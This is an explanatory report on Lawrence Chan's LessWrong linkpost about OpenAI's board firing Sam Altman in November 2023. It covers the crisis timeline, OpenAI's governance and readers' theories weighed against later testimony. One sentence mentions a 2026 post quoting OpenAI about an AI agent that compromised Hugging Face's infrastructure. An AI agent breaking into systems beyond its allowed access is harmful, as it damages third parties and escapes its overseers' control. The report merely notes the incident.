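# Lawrence Chan's LessWrong post on Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI, November 2023

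## The firing, the five days that followed, and who Lawrence Chan is

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Minutes later, Lawrence Chan, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), posted a link to the news on the forum LessWrong. Less than five days later, OpenAI and Altman agreed that he would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

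LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and the risks of AI, where many alignment researchers post. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, carries selected posts. Many LessWrong readers think advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity, so they cared who ran one of the companies closest to building it and whether anyone could overrule that person.

### How a nonprofit board came to control OpenAI

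OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. Its backers had committed $1 billion, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny part of that in the first few years, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. By 2019 they had changed their minds, because the most capable AI systems needed enormous computing power and a nonprofit could not raise the billions of dollars to pay for it. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and give its employees something like the shares that start-ups offer.

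OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling that OpenAI negotiated with each of them, and everything above it went to the nonprofit. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to OpenAI's Charter, which states its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if it meant losing their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

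Investors accepted these terms. Microsoft alone put in $13 billion, and it had no seat on the board. During the crisis, Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors did not need the consent of Microsoft or anyone else to dismiss Altman.

The January 2016 version of the nonprofit's bylaws, which it filed with California's attorney general as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the directors its only members, so they answered to no shareholders or outside electorate. A majority of the members could remove any director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. The board could also remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. But the board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing, and a special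 meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director. A majority that wanted to surprise the chief executive would therefore have had to first remove him and any ally from the board by written consent of the members, then dismiss him as an officer by unanimous written consent of the remaining directors.

Whether the directors did it this way in 2023 depends on the bylaws in force at the time. OpenAI had evidently changed at least one clause by then, because the 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors and the company listed eight in March 2019.

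By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. It would have taken five out of nine if the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had not left the board before the crisis. The BBC quotes Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, as saying that most companies of OpenAI's size have between 8 and 15 directors, with more board experience than OpenAI's directors had.

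### From the dismissal to the agreement

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever texted Altman to ask him to join a video call the next day. The board also approached Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about taking over, according to *OpenAI chaos* (2023), Axios' timeline of the crisis. Altman learned of his dismissal on the call, at about noon Pacific time on Friday (20:00 UTC), and the board made it public roughly half an hour later. The news was out by 20:40 UTC, the time on Robison's (2023) report, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Microsoft had heard "a minute" before everyone else.

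In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published on its website, the board wrote that it had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors added that this had hindered the board in its duties and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated. Murati became interim chief executive while the board searched for a permanent one, and the directors wrote that they expected a seamless transition. They listed the board's members as Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job at the company.

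Brockman announced the same day that he was leaving, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted because of "malfeasance" or anything related to the company's finances, safety or security, but he did not explain why it had acted. (Evidence that has since come out about the board's reasons is covered with the readers' arguments under Chan's post.) By then Altman's supporters were working for his return. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital wanted him back, and the news site The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him. No deal followed that day. In the evening Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote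 to employees that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back (Fortune, 2023).

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks stalled over whether the directors would stay. Murati and other senior executives wanted all of them to resign, and possible successors were already under discussion, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Microsoft had no vote in the matter, but text messages from that month show Nadella and his colleagues weighing candidates for a new board with Altman. The messages became public in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, rejected Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, with a "strong,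 strong no".

On Sunday the board refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati, who had been pressing for his return from inside the company, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. In messages from the crisis, which Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes from the trial, Murati told Altman that things looked "Directionally very bad" for him and that his replacement would be a "rando Twitch guy". Shear promised an investigation into the dismissal. He also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

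Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Accounts differ on whether this came before or after Shear's appointment. Axios lists Microsoft's offer under 19 November and Shear's appointment under 20 November, while DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* has Shear in office from the 19th, and other accounts treat the offer as Microsoft's response to his appointment. Both events happened late on Sunday night in California, when it was already Monday on the east coast. It seems more likely that Shear's appointment came first, because Nadella was still trying to get Altman his old job back until the board chose Shear.

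The offer changed the bargaining by giving OpenAI's staff somewhere to go. On Monday 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees signed an open letter calling on the board to resign and bring back Altman and Brockman. They threatened to leave otherwise, and Microsoft's new team was the obvious destination. The signatories also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what they thought about the board's reasons. Murati signed it. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, as Fortune (2023) reported that day. Of the six directors on the board the week before, only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still stood by the decision.

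They held out for another day. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board made up of Taylor as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. Altman also made concessions. He accepted an investigation into his conduct, and neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back.

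The hour of this agreement matters for reading one of Chan's comments. The best estimate is a few minutes after 06:00 UTC on Wednesday 22 November, about four days and nine and a half hours after the board announced the dismissal. Axios reported that OpenAI announced the deal "just after 10pm" on 21 November, which is just after 06:00 UTC on the 22nd if Axios meant Pacific time; it named no time zone. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) supports this reading. It carries the time 6:17 a.m. on 22 November, which fits if the site's clock runs on UTC, and it dates Altman's own post about his return to early Wednesday, which is right for New York if it was just past 10pm in San Francisco.

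Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that OpenAI made the agreement official on 29 November, confirming Altman as chief executive, with a three-member board. Brockman returned as president, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman told Axios that the new board's "highest priority" was to look at changes in governance, including whether a nonprofit should continue to control the company.

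In the end it did, in a different form. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Taylor chairs the foundation's board, and D'Angelo and Altman sit on it. It is probably harder now to fire the chief executive, as four directors did in 2023. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of documents from the Musk trial, doing so now requires the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's directors who are not employees.

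### Lawrence Chan

Chan studied computer science, logic and economics at the University of Pennsylvania and worked there with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting, on using machine learning to make forecasts. Chan then began a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. After that, Chan worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, on adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) and interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a neural network). According to *Lawrence Chan*, a biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Chan was at ARC Evals in January 2023. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Chan writes on LessWrong as LawrenceC, and the profile there now lists Chan's employer as Cal OES,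 California's emergency services office.

That list of employers leaves out a gap that covers the crisis. In a later comment, collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, Chan mentioned leaving ARC Evals "about a month and a half" after an old post about career options appeared. The description fits a post of 5 September 2023, in which Chan listed nine projects worth doing for someone who was not busy at ARC Evals. If that is the post, Chan left ARC Evals in about the third week of October, some four weeks before the board dismissed Altman, and was not working there during the crisis.

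Between leaving METR and rejoining it in August 2024, by the same account, Chan did interpretability research, helped finish other people's projects and papers, including some of METR's, and stayed involved with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk. So in November 2023 Chan knew the field from working in it and still had ties to METR, which tests the models of companies like OpenAI, but did not work for METR.

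## What Chan posted, and what Chan did not say

### The original post

OpenAI published the board's announcement at 3:28 pm Eastern time (20:28 UTC) on 17 November. Chan's post is timestamped 20:42 UTC, 14 minutes later and two minutes after the timestamp on Robison's report for Fortune. It is a linkpost, a forum post that mainly points readers to another page, and it links to the announcement rather than to press coverage.

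*Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (Chan, 2023) begins with one sentence: "Basically just the title, see the OAI [OpenAI] blog post for more details." Below it, Chan pasted two of the announcement's seven paragraphs. One contains the board's complaint about Altman's candour. In the other, the directors wrote that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission", thanked Altman for helping to found and build the company, and expressed confidence in Murati.

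Chan quoted the two paragraphs in which the board came closest to explaining itself. They include the board's appeal to its mission, but quoting them doesn't show that Chan supported the board. Someone who wanted to defend the directors' right to act would probably have quoted the paragraph that helped the board most, which Chan left out. In that paragraph, at the end of the announcement, OpenAI pointed out that most of its directors were independent, that the independent directors held no equity, and that advancing the mission remained the board's "fundamental governance responsibility".

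Chan's title is blunter than the announcement. The board used the headline "OpenAI announces leadership transition" and wrote that Altman "will depart", while Chan wrote, accurately, that he was "fired". At 21:07 UTC, 25 minutes after Chan, Larks (2023) posted the same link on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk.) Larks quoted the first four paragraphs of the announcement and added only a note about the emphasis in the quotation. Both Chan and Larks gave readers the board's text and left the discussion to them.

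### The two edits

Chan added to the post twice. The first addition starts "Also, Greg Brockman is stepping down from his board seat" and quotes the announcement on Brockman and the remaining directors.

The board had mentioned only Brockman's chairmanship, but the list of directors did not include him, which implied that he had lost his seat as well. That inference was correct, although "stepping down" suggests a choice that Brockman did not have. In a joint statement later that day, Brockman and Altman wrote that Brockman had learned on a video call that he was being removed from the board, around the time OpenAI published the announcement.

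Chan probably took this edit from a reader's comment under the post, which introduces the same two passages with the words "Also seems pretty significant". The comment and the edit both put Brockman first and the directors second, while the announcement has them the other way round. Both also introduce the list with "The remaining board members are", a phrase that is not in the announcement. At 22:12 UTC, an hour and a half after posting, Chan wrote "Thanks, edited." This is Chan's only archived comment in the thread. It probably refers to this edit, in which case Chan had made the change by then.

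The later edit reproduces Altman's farewell post on X (formerly Twitter). Altman wrote that he had loved his time at OpenAI, especially working "with such talented people", and that he would say more about his plans later. Chan introduced this with "Sam Altman tweeted the following" and closed with "Greg Brockman has also resigned."

Brockman had not resigned when Chan first posted. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* places his resignation later on Friday afternoon, so Chan was still updating the post at that point. Because Chan did not change the earlier edit, the post still quotes the board's plan for Brockman to stay, a few lines above the news of his resignation.

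Chan added nothing after that, so the post does not mention the three researchers who left that night, the talks over Altman's return, Shear's appointment or the agreement of 21 November for Altman to come back. Another reader wrote a long list of running updates in the thread, from Brockman's resignation through Shear's appointment to Microsoft's offer and then "total chaos". The list is easy to mistake for Chan's because it comes so soon after the post.

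Chan wrote 37 words of the post, not counting the title and the labels that mark the edits, and five of those probably came from the reader's comment. Chan used the 37 words to tell readers where to find the announcement, what the quotations are and what Brockman had done. Chan gave no opinion in them on Altman, the board or the safety of OpenAI's work.

### Chan's other news links

Chan had posted news in this way before and has done so since. In February 2023, Chan posted a link to an essay by Altman under the title *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI means artificial general intelligence.) Altman wrote that companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models.

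Someone on the page praises Altman for a "clear and transparent" account of his worldview while disagreeing with parts of it. This appears to be a reader's comment, so it is not good evidence that Chan thought well of Altman nine months before the dismissal.

Chan also posted links about Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. A 2026 post on the profile page of Chan's LessWrong account, LawrenceC, opens with a link to OpenAI's website and a quotation from OpenAI about a security incident in which an AI agent compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its layout is almost the same as that of the November 2023 post.

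Chan writes longer posts when making an argument. The same profile lists essays on why classical theories of deep learning failed, a sceptical review of a paper that predicts a new theory, and an examination of another paper's claim about how many parameters GPT-5.5 has. Chan's news links are usually brief, so the brevity of the post about Altman is a poor guide to how much Chan thought about the dismissal or what Chan's opinion of it was.

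### How many people read it

This report does not have the post's karma (its score from readers' votes) or a count of its readers, so only indirect evidence supports calling it widely read. The best evidence is the comment thread, which runs to several dozen comments and stayed active through the weekend as the news changed. For comparison, the post by Larks reached a score of about 135 and drew 89 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

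There are also at least two audio versions. One is from The Nonlinear Library, which uses text-to-speech software to turn what it considers the best writing from these communities into podcasts. Its narration includes both of Chan's edits, so it dates from after Brockman's resignation. It also lists the Alignment Forum as the place of publication. If that is right, the post also appeared on LessWrong's more selective sister site, where corporate news is unusual. But software can narrate a post at very little cost, and the recording doesn't show how many people listened to it.

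Chan's overall LessWrong karma, 8,130 in November 2026, doesn't show how much attention this post got either, because it combines the votes on 61 posts and 522 comments. Many regular readers of LessWrong probably saw the post, but there is no evidence for a larger claim. The attention was mostly for the news, and any early post with that title would have drawn much the same discussion.

### Chan's comments during the rest of November

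One reader in the thread asked how surprising the dismissal was to people who worked on alignment professionally, for example at Redwood Research, Chan's former employer. Someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, replied that it was shocking. Chan was as well placed to answer as almost anyone on the forum, but there is no archived reply from Chan.

Chan did comment elsewhere on LessWrong before the crisis was over. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* invited applications from would-be founders of AI safety organisations. The programme was to start in the second quarter of 2024, with a month of online preparation and two months in London, followed by coaching and help with fundraising. A reader objected that all the leading AI companies seemed to have begun as attempts to found safety organisations, and asked whether Catalyze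 had a plan to avoid producing another such company.

At 00:18 UTC on 22 November, Chan replied that this was not "actually true at all". Chan wrote that Anthropic "was explicitly a scaling lab when made", meaning a company that builds ever larger, state-of-the-art AI models, and that DeepMind did not look like an attempt to found a safety organisation either. Chan granted that people concerned with AI safety had supported Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and that "the motivation behind the orgs is indeed safety". But Chan said the people involved had known they would also be building state-of-the-art models.

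This is the closest Chan came to commenting publicly on OpenAI during the crisis. Chan sent it almost six hours before OpenAI announced the agreement for Altman's return, so it cannot be a reaction to the reinstatement. It is about what the companies' early supporters knew and intended. Chan did not use it to explain the crisis, though one could argue from it that if OpenAI's supporters expected from the start to build frontier models for the sake of safety, a clash between caution and commerce was always likely. Chan also did not respond when Catalyze answered the reader by proposing safeguards that OpenAI already had in some form, such as a charter with legal force and care in choosing investors and board members.

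The next archived comments, from 27 to 29 November, are about a trial of the dietary supplement creatine and a survey of alignment research. None mentions Altman's return, although the agreement was about a week old by then.

This record comes from a mirror of LessWrong, which may not preserve comments that Chan deleted, and it does not cover private conversations or messages. Chan's account on the Effective Altruism Forum has three comments, none of them about the crisis. One asks for better-planned projects in AI governance and community building, another is about grants for governance work, and the third discusses Cicero, Meta's AI system for playing the board game Diplomacy. No post by Chan about the crisis is known from X, but this is weaker evidence that Chan posted nothing there, because posts on X are harder to search and people often delete them.

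Chan's comment about grants does not show whether Chan supported Altman's dismissal. In it Chan, then new to managing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, reported working full time on governance and being interested in funding work "that aims to buy time for alignment research". Someone with that aim could have either welcomed or opposed the removal of a chief executive who some of his critics thought was moving too fast. Commenters under the post by Larks disagreed about how the dismissal would affect the pace of AI development. One called it short-sighted because Altman could easily start another AI company, while Greg Colbourn answered that even then progress might slow by a few months, which could matter a great deal if AGI was close.

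## What readers argued under the post, and what later evidence shows

The arguments about the dismissal under the post came from Chan's readers, not from Chan. They wrote over a few days, relying on news reports, posts on X and guesses, while the directors said almost nothing in public. Since then a law firm has reviewed the dismissal, and Altman, Murati and at least three of the four directors who removed him have testified under oath, so much of what the commenters claimed can now be checked.

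### The directors and AI risk

Readers asked early on whether the remaining directors took the dangers of AI seriously. A commenter briefly described each one. Toner was "an AI safety person", and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that ran effective altruism projects. Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. D'Angelo had signed the CAIS statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023 that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

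Others added that Sutskever and Murati had signed the statement, and then that Altman had too. Brockman had not, which one commenter believed was deliberate. The statement does little to explain the dismissal, because both Altman and two of the directors who fired him had signed it.

D'Angelo puzzled people most. One commenter, judging by D'Angelo's posts on X, thought he seemed "significantly not concerned with AI risk", but admitted this might be a misreading. D'Angelo had recently praised an article on the unintended consequences of pausing AI research, and he was enthusiastic about helping small AI companies reach a large audience. He had also written that creating AGI would probably be the most important event in history, which is compatible with either hope or fear.

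Sutskever later described a larger role for D'Angelo than anyone in the thread had. He was deposed for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, and a LessWrong user posted the text as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever testified that it was "most likely" D'Angelo who asked him to put the case against Altman in writing. If D'Angelo was as relaxed about AI risk as the commenter thought, fear of AI cannot have united the four directors.

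Sutskever's deposition is better evidence about Toner. After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that it would be consistent. He said that his own view at that point was that it "definitely" would not be.

He also described a proposal, that same weekend, for OpenAI to merge with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy about it", but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He was recalling his colleagues' views two years later, but his account fits the readers' picture of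 Toner as someone who put the mission above the company's survival.

### Why the board fired Altman

The theory with the most support in the press was that Altman had been moving too fast. Readers quoted a report that employees had been arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. At a staff meeting after the dismissal, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He replied that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". The journalist Kara Swisher's sources described a clash between Altman's drive for profit and a more cautious nonprofit side. One commenter noted that Mądry, who resigned that night, led OpenAI's team for preventing severe risks from AI, which does not fit this theory well. Another replied that Mądry had only just started in that role.

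The official finding goes against the theory. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the board, and not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

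OpenAI published only this summary, and the new board that commissioned the review was created by the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The summary is also less favourable to Altman than it may look, because WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement "accurately recounted" its reasons. The directors therefore believed that he had not been candid with them, though the summary does not settle whether they were right.

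In May 2024, Toner gave her reasons for firing Altman. She alleged that he had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors at the trial heard from both Toner and McCauley. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

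These accounts are compatible with WilmerHale's if safety mattered to the directors indirectly. They dismissed Altman because they thought they could not supervise a company building dangerous technology if its chief executive misinformed them, and they thought he had misinformed them about safety procedures, among other things. They did not dismiss him because a particular product was dangerous or because OpenAI was going too fast. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that Sutskever made a similar connection when he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI". Readers who saw a revolt against commercial speed were wrong about the directors' complaint, though probably right that they were worried about safety.

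The second theory was a power struggle. Readers quoted Swisher, who reported growing tension between Sutskever and Altman over "role and influence" and said Sutskever "got the board on his side". Sutskever's testimony confirms that he was central. He thought Altman should be fired, and he wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak.

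But Sutskever also testified that the three directors asked him for the memo after he had discussed its subject with them, so he was not simply recruiting them. The memo does involve his own position in the company, since one complaint is that Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That gives some support to the idea of a struggle over influence, though Sutskever presented it as an example of dishonesty.

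The memo had serious weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. It repeated a claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He also didn't speak to several other people who could have confirmed or denied particular episodes, because it "didn't occur" to him. By 2025 he had concluded that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale likewise found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

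Commenters had several smaller theories:

- **The GPT store.** One reader offered the "wild (probably wrong)" idea that the board had reacted to Altman's announcement of custom versions of ChatGPT, because users might be able to undo the models' safety training. Nothing since has supported this. The nearest thing is a section of Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced at the same event. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Kwon thought of an internal safety review of the model. Sutskever later admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.
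- **Undisclosed financial interests.** A commenter listed Worldcoin, Altman's cryptocurrency venture, and Y Combinator among the possibilities. This was partly right, since Toner did complain of an interest that Altman had not disclosed, but it was the startup fund.
- **Securities fraud.** One reader thought the wording of the announcement sounded like a board protecting itself. Another replied that OpenAI had issued no public securities, and a third wondered whether a fall of about $40 billion in Microsoft's market value might be enough for a case. WilmerHale's finding on finances and investors counts against the theory, and no evidence for it has come out.
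- **An anonymous insider on Reddit.** Someone linked to a user who claimed to be close to the situation. Two readers distrusted the account, one because "the tone is wrong" and the other because it read like propaganda. Neither could test it, and they were sensible not to build on it.

The comment best supported by later evidence attracted little attention. Its writer thought the dismissal made sense given employee reviews that described poor communication and possibly a toxic workplace. In 2026 McCauley testified that the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Murati said in recorded testimony that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

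Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo corroborate each other less than they seem to, because she supplied most of his material. She also signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so she evidently did not think his conduct outweighed everything else at stake that week. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict does not settle whose account is accurate, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, which was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

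### gwern and the fight over board seats

None of these theories explains why the directors acted so suddenly. The fullest explanation from that week, based on counting votes, came from the pseudonymous writer gwern in a different LessWrong discussion.

After three directors left in 2023, six remained. In gwern's account, Altman thought he could rely on Brockman and Sutskever, with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo on the other side. With the board split three to three, neither side could appoint new directors. Altman then tried to get rid of Toner, citing a paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. With Toner gone, he would have had three votes to two and could have filled the empty seats with people of his choice. But Sutskever was not on his side, so for a short time there were four votes against Altman. The four directors used them without warning because they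 did not expect the majority to last.

A reader objected that this did not explain the hurry, because Toner seemed safe. A vote to remove her would have tied three to three if Sutskever backed Altman and failed four to two if he did not. gwern answered that Altman would have used the paper to pressure Toner until she left, and would never have let it come to a formal vote because that would have admitted open warfare.

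Sutskever's deposition supports much of this. He agreed that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to change, and said he meant a moment when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which came with "a sequence of rapid departures". He also testified that he had discussed Toner's possible removal with Altman and had "at least at one point" expressed support for it. Altman therefore had good reason to count on him, as gwern had supposed.

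gwern went too far in writing that the fight over Toner "explains everything". Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He objected to the word "planning", because removal had not seemed feasible before, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* likewise has him thinking about his concerns for about a year. Republic World reported that he had spent the year gathering evidence, which is a stronger claim than the one in his deposition. Either way, his complaints were older than the dispute over the paper.

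Within weeks, gwern added reports that senior executives had complained to the board about matters unrelated to Toner. gwern also cited a New Yorker report that directors had compared notes and felt Altman had falsely told some of them that others supported her removal. Someone familiar with Altman's view said he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board. If the directors' version is right, the fight over Toner's seat threatened their majority and gave them a new example of the dishonesty they already suspected. The best reading is that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, and that the vote count explains the timing.

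### Whether the firing helped safety

One commenter welcomed the firing because of the incentive it created. The commenter argued that people who speed up AI development profit so much personally that they should lose control of their lab soon afterwards, even if their motives are altruistic. Then only those "prepared to personally lose it all within 3 years" would do it. They generally disliked leadership upheavals among people working on AI safety, because broken alliances give outsiders a way in, but thought the risk might be worth taking in this case.

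For this to work, the removal has to last, other executives have to see it as a punishment for going too fast, and the profit at stake has to be personal. Altman was back in under five days and regained his board seat in March 2024, whereas three of the directors who removed him lost theirs. WilmerHale found that the pace of development was not the reason for his removal, which makes the second condition less likely to hold. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that he was taking no equity in the restructured company, so the third is doubtful in his case. Executives elsewhere probably learned, if anything, that a chief executive with the loyalty of staff and investors can survive a hostile board.

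A commenter on the opposing side argued that firing Altman was "really a one time use card", which made sense "at the precipice of AGI, but not before that". The commenter guessed that Microsoft had probably threatened to withdraw its money and computing power, and that Altman's next company would overtake a weakened OpenAI anyway. A related fear was that money would flow to for-profit labs with no board like OpenAI's.

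The guess about Microsoft remains unproven. Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI, but ABC7 News also reported his testimony that Microsoft had prepared to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. That plan was enough to make the employees' threat to leave believable, and the directors who used their power to fire Altman did lose that power.

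The weaker part of the argument is the advice to wait, which assumes that the board could have kept its power to dismiss Altman until the stakes were higher. If gwern was right about the votes, the majority might have disappeared within weeks, and a board that waited would have lost its chance to dismiss him. A better option was to use the same votes more slowly, by appointing new directors, checking Sutskever's evidence and preparing an explanation for the staff. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and that misjudgement did more damage than the timing of the dismissal.

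Some readers had hoped that OpenAI would become safer under Sutskever's influence. One had thought him among the best leaders for an AI safety project, but had begun to doubt this by the end of the exchange because the dismissal looked so erratic. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

### Whether investors took the nonprofit seriously

One commenter expected investors to take the nonprofit status of companies like OpenAI "more seriously" in future. Microsoft, the largest investor, did so within two weeks by getting an observer seat on the board.

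The restructuring in October 2025 was the larger test. OpenAI replaced the capped returns of 2019 with ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, which must by law advance a stated mission and consider everyone its work affects as well as its shareholders. OpenAI said that when the deal closed, the nonprofit foundation held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

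The nonprofit kept its formal control but gave up its claim to all profits above the cap. People disagree about whether it got a fair price. According to Transformer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a sale at market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. OpenAI pointed to the nonprofit's warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

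OpenAI's foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with holdings of about $167 billion, of which $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. These figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of that wealth is a stake in the company the foundation is supposed to restrain, which gives its directors a reason their predecessors in 2023 did not have to care about the share price.

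Investors kept backing OpenAI after the crisis. The share sale that the crisis endangered valued the company at $86 billion, while OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gave a valuation of $852 billion, about ten times as much. By June 2026 OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). The commenter was right if "more seriously" meant that investors would want better terms, and wrong if it meant that they would hold back. The restructuring can't be credited to the November crisis alone, since OpenAI also needed the new structure to raise money. The fear that investors would abandon OpenAI for laboratories without a nonprofit in charge has not come true, though OpenAI now looks much more like those laboratories than it did.

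### Whether alignment researchers knew beforehand

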